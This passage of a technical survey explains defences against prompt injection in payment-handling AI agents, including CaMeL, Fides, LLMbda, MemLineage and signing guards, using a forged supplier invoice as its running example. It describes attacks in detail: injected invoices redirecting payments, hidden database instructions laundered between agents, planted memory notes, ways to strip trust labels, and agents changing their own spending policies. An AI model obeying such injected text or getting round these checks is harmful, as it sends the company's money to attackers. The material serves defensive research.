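DeepMind's solution, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a provenance label to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of the system, describe how CaMeL handles a request:

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
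3. When the program needs something from a document, it calls the quarantined model like any other function and specifies the type of answer it expects.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that looks at the tool, the values and their labels, and then allows or refuses the call.

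For the Northwind payment, the privileged model might write this program. The comments show the labels that the interpreter would attach.

```
invoice = find_invoice("Northwind", "December")      # untrusted
account = quarantined_model("Find the account number",
                            invoice,
                            output=AccountNumber)    # untrusted
send_payment(recipient=account,                      # untrusted
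             amount=4800)                            # trusted: from the request
```

The program contains one call to `send_payment`, and nothing written in the invoice can add another. The type `AccountNumber` also stops the quarantined model from returning a paragraph of instructions. But the attacker's account number is a valid `AccountNumber`, so the interpreter can block the payment only on the basis of its label. A sensible policy requires both the recipient and the amount to be trusted, so it would block this payment because the recipient is untrusted.

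The company can set the policy to refuse, in which case Northwind doesn't get paid. It can have the interpreter ask the employee, who then has to know whether the number is right. Or it can give the agent a better source, such as a payee list, which holds recipients that the company approved in advance through a channel the agent can't write to:

```
account = payee_list["Northwind"]                    # trusted
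send_payment(recipient=account, amount=4800)
```

The name and the amount both come from the employee's request, so every value in this payment is trusted and a forged invoice cannot change them. If the employee had asked the agent to pay whatever Northwind had billed, the amount would come from the invoice, and the policy would also have to handle that untrusted value.

A label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct, so a payee list with a mistake in it still counts as trusted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, similarly distinguishes information that influenced an action from information that justified it.

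Someone also has to write and update the policies. DeepMind's researchers list this among CaMeL's limitations, along with the risk that people asked for approval too often will approve everything. One partly offsetting benefit is that the quarantined model has an easier job than the planner, so it can be small and cheap. The company may be able to run it on its own computers, in which case the planning model's provider never receives the company's invoices.

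### Fides

CaMeL's planner writes a complete program before execution starts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes Fides, a system that keeps the ordinary loop in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. Fides labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted (its integrity) and as public or secret (its confidentiality).

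When the model produces something, nobody can tell which parts of its prompt mattered, so the software combines the labels of everything in the prompt:

$$\ell_{\text{out}} = \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n$$

The operator $\sqcup$ combines labels into the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. An output is therefore untrusted if any input is untrusted, and secret if any input is secret. Labels can also be lists of people. If Ann and Bo may read one file, and Bo and Cy may read another, only Bo may read a summary of both. For integrity, the lists of possible writers are merged, since anyone who could write to either file could have influenced the summary.

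With these labels alone, as under MITRE's low-water-mark policy, an agent could not pay anyone after reading the invoice. Fides avoids this by checking each field of a tool result before passing it to the model. Fields that would make the context less trusted or more secret go into variables, as in Willison's design, and the model receives the rest. For example, it might receive an email's date and sender, but only a variable name in place of the body.

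The model can use a variable in a later tool call without opening it, or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also open the variable, which gives its context the worse label. When a job needs only a small piece of information, such as whether the mailbox contains an invoice from Northwind, Fides can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. An attacker may be able to make the answer wrong, but controls only one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. If the answer is one of $n$ options, the attacker controls at most $\log_2 n$ bits. The company can then decide whether answers this limited may affect a payment.

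Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. One allows a consequential action only if the choice of tool and all the values passed to it are trusted. The other allows the agent to send information only to people permitted to read it. The second policy limits what a successful injection can leak, but it doesn't stop the injection itself.

### Noninterference

The strongest guarantee that labels can give is noninterference, which means that if two runs of an agent differ only in their untrusted inputs, everything labelled trusted at the end is the same in both. For example, one run might receive Northwind's invoice and the other a forgery. If the payment policy accepts only trusted account numbers, the forged invoice can't have affected the account number it accepts.

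Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, prove a version of this for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal mathematical model of computation, with commands for prompting a language model, for copying or clearing a conversation, and for testing labels. Language models choose their words at random, so the theorem is about probabilities:

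$$C_0 \sim_m C_1 \;\wedge\; e_0 \sim_m e_1 \;\Rightarrow\; [\![pc \vdash C_0, e_0]\!]_m \smile [\![pc \vdash C_1, e_1]\!]_m$$

$C$ is the agent's conversation with the model, and $e$ is its program together with its data. The level $m$ belongs to an imagined observer, who in our case sees only trusted values. The relation $\sim_m$ means that two things look the same to this observer. The label of whatever has determined the program's path so far is $pc$. The double brackets stand for the probabilities of the results as the observer sees them. The symbol $\smile$ means that any difference between the two sets of probabilities could come from runs that never finish. If every run finishes, the probabilities are identical.

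The exception for unfinished runs means that a forged invoice may still prevent Northwind from getting paid, because a run that breaks a policy stops, but the invoice can't redirect the money. Garby and colleagues also show that the difference between the two sets of probabilities is at most the average chance that a run fails to finish.

The proofs were checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running, and the interpreter that calls the model was also verified. The guarantee still depends on people to label data sources correctly and to put a check on every sensitive tool.

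Fides has a weaker guarantee, called explicit secrecy. It covers secrets that the agent copies directly into public places, but not what an observer could infer from the tools the agent chooses to call. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would effectively forbid an agent from writing anything public after reading a secret.

Strict integrity rules out some useful work for the same reason. For example, an employee may want the agent to pay the account printed on an invoice. LLMbda therefore has an `endorse` command, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. Anyone who reviews the program can see where this happens. A second theorem shows that endorsing a value can't leak secrets, but the endorsed value is no longer protected against forgery.

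### AgentDojo's banking tasks

Most tests of these systems use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office, a team chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each simulation has user tasks, attacker goals and places where an attacker could realistically insert text, such as the body of an email. The software runs every user task with every attacker goal, then inspects the simulated accounts and files to see whether the agent completed the user's task, achieved the attacker's goal or did both. It doesn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

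The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs of tasks and attacks. By June 2026 there were over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The bank has 11 tools, and its 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals make 144 pairs. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a December bill stored in a text file. In one attack, the injected text tells the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

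*AutoDojo* (2026) classifies 11 of the 16 banking tasks as "parameter-open", 4 as fully specified and 1 as "action-open". Judging by the names, in most of the tasks the user says what to do but leaves the agent to find some value. The Northwind payment is like this, because the employee gives no account number.

The table shows results for the banking tasks. Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Garby and colleagues tested Randori, their own agent written in LLMbda, and reran CaMeL for comparison. They ran each pair three times, but not all their CaMeL runs finished.

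| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 48 of 144 |
| Fides, policies off | GPT-4o | 65.0% | 7 of 144 |
| Fides, policies on | GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0 of 144 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |

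Even without its policies, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 pairs, the attacker needs a tool or file that a legitimate plan for the user's task would not include. An agent that plans before it reads will generally resist these attacks, whatever its policies are. AgentDojo's banking tests therefore mostly measure whether an attacker can add an action, and less whether an attacker can insert a false value into an action the user asked for.

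Fides's result of zero has a similar limitation, because the policies in this test checked whether untrusted text had influenced the choice of tool, but not the values passed to it. Under the same policies, an agent could have taken the attacker's account number from a forged invoice and sent a payment to it, as long as the number stayed in a variable. Costa and colleagues say that a stricter policy could also require trusted values, but it would probably block more of the user's tasks.

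In both of Randori's failures, the user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori's planner had endorsed the file, so the agent paid. The attack closely resembles the forged Northwind invoice. CaMeL's developers had already encountered it in their own tests and excluded it from the threats CaMeL addresses, because the user did ask the agent to follow the file's instructions.

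Garby and colleagues also ran Randori on two other models, with and without permission to endorse. Removing the permission lowered task completion from 75 to 62.5 per cent on one model and from 64.6 to 54.2 per cent on the other. No attack succeeded on either model, with or without the permission, so their only evidence that forbidding endorsement prevents attacks is the two failures on GPT-5.2.

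The comparison between Randori and CaMeL is less clear than the table makes it look. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and its designers used the benchmark's tasks to guide the language's design. With 16 tasks, the margins of error are also wide, at 26.6 percentage points for CaMeL's 37.5 per cent and 18.9 for Randori's 75 per cent. The drop in CaMeL's score when its policies are on is more convincing, because Garby and colleagues repeated the test with another model and got 37.5 per cent again.

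A stronger planner recovers some of the lost work. Across AgentDojo's four environments, Fides completed 8 per cent more tasks with GPT-4o than an ordinary agent under the same policies, and 16 per cent more with o1, an early reasoning model. The travel tasks improved most, from 41 to 68 per cent, because o1 was better at handling variables whose contents it couldn't see.

### When an untrusted value gets a trusted label

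Garby and colleagues found several ways CaMeL's interpreter could lose a value's label. The simplest was to insert an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, which made the value trusted. An account number from an invoice could therefore pass a policy check if the plan first put it into a sentence.

Another gap arises when a program doesn't take a branch. Garby and colleagues demonstrate it with a secret bank balance, using a trick that the computer scientist J. S. Fenton described in 1974. The same reasoning applies to integrity. Suppose the company has approved two accounts for Northwind, and the plan contains this code:

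```
keep_first = True
use_second = True
if quarantined_model("Does it ask for the second account?",
                     invoice, output=YesNo):
    keep_first = False
if keep_first:
    use_second = False
```

If the invoice contains a request for the second account, `keep_first` becomes false and gets an untrusted label. The program skips the last line, so `use_second` stays true and keeps its trusted label. If the invoice contains no such request, `keep_first` stays true and trusted, so the last line sets `use_second` to false, again with a trusted label. In both cases the invoice determines the value of `use_second`, but that value is labelled trusted.

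An interpreter that changes labels only on the branches it takes can't detect this. LLMbda prevents the equivalent problem in its conversations by stopping any run that tries to add a message to a trusted conversation while an untrusted value determines the program's path. The gap probably poses little danger in the Northwind case, because the attacker can't write the plan. The privileged model would have to produce such code by accident, and even then the attacker could only choose between two approved accounts.

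Retries can leak data in a different way. When a CaMeL program fails, ordinary Python code outside the interpreter has the privileged model write a new one, and the labels start afresh. But the new program depends on why the old one failed, which may depend on untrusted or secret data. Whether a policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit, so a loop that keeps retrying can reveal a whole secret. CaMeL censors the error messages to reduce this risk, but this provides no formal guarantee.

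Randori instead lets the model test and repair its program in a simulated world that no outside text can reach, and then run the finished version for real. This also helps avoid duplicate payments, because an agent that retries a half-finished program on live accounts may repeat a transfer that has already gone through.

### Branches and other agents

Untrusted data can still affect what happens after the plan is fixed. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that in CaMeL such data can select among the plan's existing branches but can't create new ones. If the Northwind plan has one branch for dollar invoices and another for euro invoices, whoever writes the invoice chooses which branch runs.

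The privileged model can also write a plan with so many branches that it barely restricts the agent. In one banking task, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two of Garby and colleagues' runs of CaMeL without policies, the model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool it had, so that the program could carry out whatever instructions the file contained, and the attacker's text then controlled the agent almost as if there had been no plan.

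Peters-Gill and colleagues found a bigger problem in systems where one agent gives tasks to others. They built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without policies on GPT-5.2. A coordinating agent had a database agent fetch information about job applicants, summarised it, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address.

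The injection did not change the plans of the coordinator or the database agent. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the hidden instruction and added an email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". It resembles the theft from Grok's wallet, where Bankr's bot treated a stranger's words as the owner's.

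They also prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any system of this type with more than one agent and at least one untrusted tool can fail in this way, so protecting each agent separately is rarely enough. Their replacement, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planner reads only the instructions. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

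A company whose email assistant passes requests to its payment agent would need a separation like this. It would also need the labels to stay attached to a value when an agent saves it to memory and reads it back in a later session.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL applies its policies when the program reaches a tool call. A plan that takes the account number from the invoice will run until the payment, use up several calls to models and tools, and only then fail. CaMeLoT reads the program first. It turns the plan into a map of every path the program could take, marks which values would be untrusted at each point, and has an existing piece of verification software search the map for a violation. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule for payments:

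$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{call\_send\_money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient\_tainted} \lor \text{amount\_tainted})\big)$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path", and a tainted value is one that depends on untrusted data. If some path breaks the rule, the software returns that path as a counterexample, and the privileged model uses it to repair the plan. For the Northwind payment, the model might replace the account number from the invoice with the one on the payee list. No tool has run at this stage, so the feedback can't contain anything from the invoice. Retrying with this feedback is therefore safer than retrying with error messages from a live run.

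Rules of this kind can also cover the order of events, such as requiring approval before any payment. CaMeL's own policies apply to one tool call at a time and can't easily express this. CaMeLoT can't determine in advance how often a loop will repeat, so it handles loops conservatively and sometimes rejects a safe plan. Rules that depend on actual values, such as a limit on an amount read from an invoice, still can't be checked until the program runs.

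### When the plan depends on the document

An agent can plan in advance how to pay a named supplier's invoice, but if an employee asks it to read a letter from Northwind and deal with it, the right plan depends on the letter. Costa and colleagues class 7 of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks as dependent on data, but only 2 of its 40 office tasks. *AutoDojo* puts only one banking task in its "action-open" class, so the count depends heavily on the definition. Under either definition, a fixed plan helps least with these tasks.

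In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) accept that the agent will read untrusted text and change its plans. Their system, TACIT, has the agent write its actions as code in the Scala programming language. Before the code runs, a compiler checks that it uses only the permissions the agent holds. These permissions are objects much like the capabilities Hardy wanted for the compiler at Tymshare. An injected instruction may lead the model to write harmful code, but the compiler will reject any code that needs a permission the agent lacks. According to Garby and colleagues, TACIT failed only one of nearly 2,000 AgentDojo trials, and that failure came from the way AgentDojo scores a hotel review.

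This protects payments only as far as the permissions restrict them. If the agent may pay any account, code that pays the attacker compiles without an error. If it may pay only suppliers on the payee list, an injected letter can at worst make it pay a real supplier too early, too often or too much.

Fides could have the quarantined model read the letter and pick from a menu of a few options, such as paying the invoice, asking the employee or filing the letter. The agent then follows a plan prepared for that option. An attacker who writes the letter can still control which option the model picks. If "pay the invoice" always uses the account on the payee list, the money goes to Northwind. But if the menu also includes "update the supplier's bank details", the attacker can have the model pick that first, then wait for the next invoice to be paid to the new account.

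## How can memory inform an agent without authorising a payment?

CaMeL and Fides attach provenance labels to data during a single run. If the software doesn't save those labels with the agent's memories, an agent that refuses to send money to an account number from a stranger's email may do so a month later because the number appears in its own notes.

### How a stranger's sentence becomes the agent's own note

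*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's memory can lose the source of an instruction. In one example, a web page tells the agent to resume a certain workflow whenever it sets up monitoring. The model that condenses the session into a memory keeps the instruction but records the workflow as the user's, omitting that it came from a web page.

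The researchers asked six fairly small open models to write memory notes from sessions that contained outside text, but did not ask them to track sources. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, at least 95.8 per cent of the notes presented the outside text as the user's history, an established procedure or something the user had confirmed. In a separate set of synthetic scenarios, notes written by Qwen2.5-14B led to the unauthorised action 93.3 per cent of the time. A prompt injection filter did not lower this rate.

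Their remedy is a rule that a summary may preserve information but may not raise its authority. If a note makes a claim $q$, and the sources supporting that claim are $o_1, o_2, \dots$, then

$$\text{auth}(q) \le \min_i \text{auth}(o_i)$$

This approach is close to MITRE's integrity policy, extended across sessions. The software records the note's sources and ignores any claims in the note about itself, so the words "confirmed by the user" have no effect without a recorded confirmation. A claim from a web page can support further reading, but a purchase needs the user's confirmation, which can have an expiry date and a maximum amount. In the tests, no unauthorised high-risk action passed this check. The result depends on correct labels and does not cover attacks that trick the user into confirming.

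### MemLineage

To apply such a rule, the software has to know which sources a note came from after a model has rewritten them. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, describe a memory system that keeps a family tree of its entries:

1. Each entry contains the text, its writer, the time, and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the source data and of the prompt in which the model wrote it. It also has a trust level, a list of parent entries and a weight for each parent.
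2. The software signs all these fields with the writer's private key. Anyone who later changes the text, the trust level or the parents makes the signature invalid.
3. It records the entry in a log that only grows. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log and leaves the original record in place.
4. When the agent writes a new entry, the software treats the entries it has just retrieved as possible parents. It estimates how much each one influenced the new text, on a scale from 0 to 1.
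5. The new entry inherits the worst trust level among the parents whose weight is above a threshold.
6. When the agent retrieves an entry, the software checks the signature and the log, and attaches the trust level to the text.
7. Before a sensitive action, a gate reads those trust levels and decides whether the action may go ahead.

Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number is worse. For a new entry $c$ with parents $p$, weights $w$ and threshold $\tau$, step 5 is

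$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p \,:\, w(p,c) > \tau} \text{trust}(p)$$

If the agent summarises the attacker's November email, and later summarises that summary, both notes stay untrusted as long as every link has a weight above $\tau$. The signature alone would not mark them as untrusted, because the agent wrote both.

The gate checks each value in a tool call separately. An untrusted note may be in the prompt when the agent pays Northwind, but it may not supply the recipient. If it does, the gate can refuse the payment, ask the user, or remove the note and have the model try again. It can also replace only the recipient with one from an approved source.

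### Estimating descent

The weights in step 4 are the least certain part of the design. The simplest method gives every retrieved entry a weight of 1. This catches every parent the software knows about, but it also marks a note as untrusted because of an unrelated email. An agent that reads supplier emails all day could soon have very few trusted notes.

A more selective method asks a second language model to score how much each parent influenced the new entry. This model reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to manipulate it into giving a low score. If no parent scores above the threshold, MemLineage labels the new entry as trusted. Ouyang and Hou limit the length of the text and present it to the model as data, but they acknowledge that some risk remains.

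Scores may also fall as a chain gets longer. If the judge scores the first link at 0.9 and each later link at 70 per cent of the one before, the first five scores are 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary becomes trusted because its score is below the threshold. A lower threshold prevents this but marks more harmless notes as untrusted.

### What the MemLineage tests measured

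The main test used three scripted attacks. One planted entries under an unknown writer, one got a poisoned entry saved under the agent's own key, and one had the agent summarise a stranger's text. Signatures alone stopped only the first. MemLineage stopped all three, using the simplest weights. Since the script fixed every step, these results show that the mechanism works as designed but don't measure how often it would work in practice.

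Ouyang and Hou also compared it with two cruder designs. One withholds stored memories, and the other blocks sensitive actions whenever the context contains anything untrusted. The last column covers 13 legitimate actions, such as bank transfers and emails, whose prompts contained both trusted and untrusted material.

| Design | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks allowed | Mixed actions completed |
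|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures only | 1 of 3 | 4 of 4 | Not reported |
| Withhold memories | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | Not reported |
| Distrust the whole context | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 13 |
| MemLineage | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 9 of 13 |

MemLineage therefore refused none of the four harmless tasks, but that is a small sample, and the tasks were also scripted. The mixed actions are a harder test of usefulness because real payments usually involve some untrusted text.

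The tests with live models used small samples. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attacker's action in five of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, though the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16 per cent. When the researchers made the agent deliberately trusting and tested it on six of AgentDojo's banking pairs, the attacker succeeded in all six without a defence and in none with the gate. The agent completed only two of the six user tasks when bad payments were refused, and four when the bad values were replaced. But the replacements came from the benchmark's correct answers, which stood in for a trusted record of the bill that a company would have to supply itself.

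The tests provide little evidence about the language-model judge, because a script supplied its scores. The attacker's action went ahead when the agent saved a note without recording the untrusted source as its parent. It also went ahead when the source had a weight of 0.2, below the threshold of 0.3. A stricter setting, which refuses sensitive actions based on notes with no recorded parent, prevented the first failure but also blocked a legitimate reminder that the user had saved directly.

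Writing a memory entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries took about 0.7, which is little compared with the roughly 100 to 1,000 milliseconds that a call to a large model takes. The language-model judge would add a call to a small model for every entry the agent writes.

### Should software estimate influence at all?

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) argues that defences should not rely on a record of where a memory came from if an attacker can break that record. An agent's summary can drop the link to its source, a trusted tool can repeat an attacker's text, and several planted notes can appear to confirm one another.

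Louck's system sets a memory entry's authority by the channel it arrived through. Entries from the user or a trusted tool can support an action, the agent's own notes can only inform one, and untrusted text can't support one. Anything made from untrusted text stays untrusted, including the output of a trusted tool that received it. To pay an account number that came from an untrusted note, the agent needs either agreement from two independent trusted sources, such as an internal registry and a bank, or a fresh approval from the user. The approval works once, for one recipient and one amount.

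Louck reports that, in tests on eight models, laundering attacks succeeded up to 68 per cent of the time against existing defences and never against the new system. The comparison used Louck's own approximation of MemLineage, so the 68 per cent figure does not measure Ouyang and Hou's software. Louck also checked the design by computer, in a model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and found no violation in any of its 3,270 reachable states. Louck extends the result to larger memories with a separate argument, made partly by hand.

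The two designs are closer than Louck's criticism suggests. Software still has to know what went into a summary before it can mark the summary as untrusted, and counting every untrusted input resembles MemLineage with all weights set to 1. Counting every untrusted input seems right for a recipient's account number, because the company can keep a trusted copy elsewhere. For less dangerous uses, such as drafting a reply to a supplier, an estimate may be good enough.

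### Tracing influence after the fact

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which works out after a run whether untrusted text influenced an action. It builds a graph of the agent's tool calls and saves its labels with each memory, so it can, for example, trace a December payment back to a November email.

NeuroTaint first checks whether the source's content appears in the action. It adds a unique code to outside text and checks whether the code reappears, then looks for shared wording, and then uses embeddings to compare meanings, both for the whole document and for smaller pieces. If the December payment contained the account number from the forged email, the check for shared wording could find the match.

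A source can change what an agent does even if none of the source's words appear in the result. For example, an email might say that the company now pays all suppliers early. NeuroTaint replaces the email with neutral text, then has a language model predict whether the agent would still have taken the same action and estimate its own confidence in that prediction.

The researchers built a benchmark of 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. Half the scenarios involved real influence and half did not. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real cases and raised 16 false alarms. It found 28 of the 30 cases that crossed sessions or agents. Fides, whose labels don't persist after a run ends, found 5. Seven of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved text that models had paraphrased over several steps.

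The false alarms are more worrying for an accounts department. All 14 cases in which the action shared a topic with an untrusted source but did not depend on it raised false alarms, accounting for 14 of the 16. A genuine payment to Northwind and a forged email about Northwind will always share a topic. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the flagged cases to decide which actions were unsafe, it cleared all 16 false alarms, but also 8 of the correctly flagged cases.

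An audit after the run can help the company clean up by finding the notes and payment records that depend on the November email, but it can't recover an irreversible payment. The audit added about a quarter of a second per unit of execution, so a company could run it routinely.

### Simpler limits on memory

A company can reduce the problem without tracing descent.

Separate memories for each user and channel would have kept the stranger's Discord message out of the ElizaOS agent's transfer on X. They would also stop customers from teaching a shared agent false associations, as in MINJA. But the agent could no longer use in one place what it learned in another, so a chat complaint about a faulty delivery might not reach the person paying the invoice. Separation doesn't stop the Northwind email, because it arrives in the same mailbox as the real invoices.

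Expiry dates limit how long a planted note stays in memory. If notes from emails expire after 14 days, an early November note will be gone by the December payment. But the same rule deletes the genuine record of November's payment, which could have shown the agent that the account had changed. The attacker can also send the email again in December. And if each new summary gets a new expiry date, a false statement can survive indefinitely. A summary should therefore expire when its earliest source does.

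The company can also stop the agent from automatically saving anything it learns from untrusted sources. The agent then remembers only what its owner tells it or approves. It has to search the mailbox again for a supplier's new contact or delivery date, which takes longer and may miss something. The agent may still find the attacker's email in the mailbox in December, but it will read it as an email from a particular sender rather than as its own note.

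### A register for payment details

These limits don't establish which account belongs to Northwind, so the company can keep its payee list as a structured register, separate from the agent's notes. Each record contains a supplier's name, account and currency, and shows who last changed the record and when. The agent can read the register but has no tool for changing it. Only an authenticated owner can change it, through a separate login.

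A search of ordinary memory can return a planted note alongside a genuine one, or instead of it. A register lookup uses the supplier's exact identifier and returns one record or none. If it returns none, the agent can't pay until someone adds the supplier to the register.

The drawback is that a person has to handle every new supplier and every change of bank. This extra work should be modest for a company with regular suppliers, because supplier accounts change much less often than invoices arrive. A register also holds only the fields its designers planned, so a note that Northwind offers a discount for early payment belongs in ordinary memory.

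The login does not guarantee that the owner's input is trustworthy. *PerMIT* (2026), another design for secure memory, requires a channel that distinguishes what a user types from what they paste, and treats pasted text as attacker-controlled. An owner who copies the account number from the forged email into the register brings untrusted data in through a trusted login. Distinguishing typed from pasted text offers limited protection, because the owner can also type the attacker's number.

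An attacker might instead plant a note that the owner has already confirmed the new account. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) proposes checking such claims against a tamper-evident record of what the software actually did. If the record contains no confirmation step, the agent has to perform one, however convincing the note is.

### What trusted hardware adds

Signatures and registers still depend on the computer that runs them. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program in isolation, so even the machine's operator can't change its memory unnoticed. It can also issue a certificate showing which program it ran. Allen and colleagues describe two uses for agent memory: running the agent inside the environment, and having the environment fetch data only from authenticated sources.

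This mainly helps against an insider or a dishonest hosting company, neither of which is part of the Northwind threat model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting this hardware to large models a significant engineering challenge.

The hardware can't make false information from a source true, just as a signature can't make a price correct. If a forged Northwind email arrived in the company's mailbox, the hardware would store it unaltered.

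It also does not prevent rollback on its own. Suppose the company removed an old Northwind account from its register in October because criminals had taken it over. The machine's operator could restart the program from a September copy, which still lists that account and contains only valid signatures. The operator could also run two copies of the program with different histories.

Allen and colleagues describe systems in which protected programs on several machines keep a shared counter, so that an outdated copy can be detected. A public blockchain can play a similar role. But they cite research that found that such connections to blockchains are often flawed, and that implementing them correctly can slow the system considerably.

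### The Northwind note in December

When the agent saves its November note about Northwind's supposed new account, the memory software labels the note as external and records the attacker's email as its source.

In December the employee asks the agent to pay the invoice, and the agent retrieves the note. But the payment tool takes the account only from the register, which still has the old one. The agent sees that the two differ and asks the owner whether Northwind has changed banks, adding that the only evidence is an email from November. Until the owner answers, the agent can hold the payment or send it to the registered account. Holding it is safer if the invoice isn't due yet, because the old account might be closed if Northwind has changed banks.

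If the owner finds that the email is false, the register stays as it is and Northwind gets its money. The agent can then delete the note and anything derived from it. If the change is genuine, the owner updates the register through their own login, and the agent reads the new account from there. The owner's reply to the agent doesn't change the register in either case, so a planted note that imitates such a reply can't change it either. The attacker can then succeed only by convincing the owner, who may look for the supplier's phone number in the same forged email.

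## What can be checked at the moment of signing?

A supplier register protects the Northwind payment only if the agent has no other way to move the money. An agent that can also swap tokens, or approve other addresses to withdraw them, could lose the $200,000 without looking up a supplier. All of these actions need a signature, so a check at signing covers every tool.

### Who holds the key?

A guard is software between the agent and the signing key that can refuse a proposed transaction. In the safest arrangement, the guard holds the key. It receives the transaction and the owner's policy, but not the agent's conversation, the invoice or the stored notes. An injected sentence can still change what the agent proposes, but it never reaches the guard. The drawback is that the guard can't check the transaction against what the employee asked for.

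Hiding the private key from the model does not by itself prevent unauthorised payments, since an ElizaOS plugin signs whatever transfer the model requests. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* describes a product that keeps keys in Coinbase's own infrastructure, outside the model's prompt, and also lets the owner set a spending limit for each transaction and each session. By contrast, Mao and colleagues cite OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, as an example of a design in which the model controls private keys directly or has delegated authority to sign. An attacker who steers a model that holds the key can bypass the checks on signing altogether.

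The guard is also a target because it holds the key. Algithami notes a shift towards threshold and multi-party signing, where several parties each hold a share of the signing power, so an attacker who compromises one party can't sign alone.

The policy needs the same protection as the key, because an agent that can change the policy can raise its own limit. Coinbase requires a separate permission for changing policies, which a company can withhold from its agent's access key. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, confirms each change with a code emailed to the owner. As in the test at Cornell Tech and Yale, this fails if the agent can read the owner's inbox. Such an agent can also log in by itself. The codes should therefore go to a mailbox that the accounts agent can't open.

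### Payee lists and caps

The simplest policy is to sign payments only to accounts on the payee list. A stablecoin payment on a blockchain is a call to the token's contract, and the payee's address is one of the values inside the call. The guard has to check that value, because the address being called is the token's contract no matter who is being paid. Circle therefore offers separate lists for contracts and recipients. If a company puts the USDC contract on its contract list and sets no recipient rule, the agent can approve any address to withdraw USDC.

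Caps limit what an attacker can take when the list fails. Circle's global limit requires four caps, per transaction, day, week and month, each at least as large as the one before. An owner who sets none gets a default of 100 USDC a month, too little to pay Northwind. With caps of $5,000, $10,000, $15,000 and $30,000, the December invoice would go through, and an attacker who could redirect every payment would get at most $30,000 of the $200,000 in a month. Circle counts an approval at its full amount when the agent submits it, so an unlimited approval exceeds any cap. But the caps don't cancel existing approvals. An address with an old approval can withdraw tokens without going through Circle, so a company should cancel old approvals before it relies on the caps.

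Coinbase's *Policy Engine* checks each request against an ordered list of rules and takes the action given by the first rule that matches. If none matches, it rejects the request. This default helps with attacks the owner didn't foresee. But if a broad rule that accepts transactions comes before a narrow one that rejects some of them, the narrow rule never takes effect.

### Limited keys and smart-contract wallets

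An owner can also limit how long an agent may make payments. *Create a payment session*, a page in the Amazon Web Services documentation, describes sessions with an expiry time and an optional budget, such as $100 for an hour. Once the agent reaches either limit, the service denies further payments. If the company opens a session only when an employee asks for a payment, an agent that reads an injected instruction overnight has no open session to pay from.

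A session key does something similar on a blockchain. The agent uses this second key, which has restricted rights, instead of the owner's main key. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, does this with a session account that holds no tokens of its own. The owner might let this account spend 10 USDC a day on ether for a month. In the underlying system, an account can add restrictions when it passes on its authority, but it can't remove any. If a company gives its agent a limit of $10,000, the agent can give a helper agent a limit of $5,000 but not $20,000.

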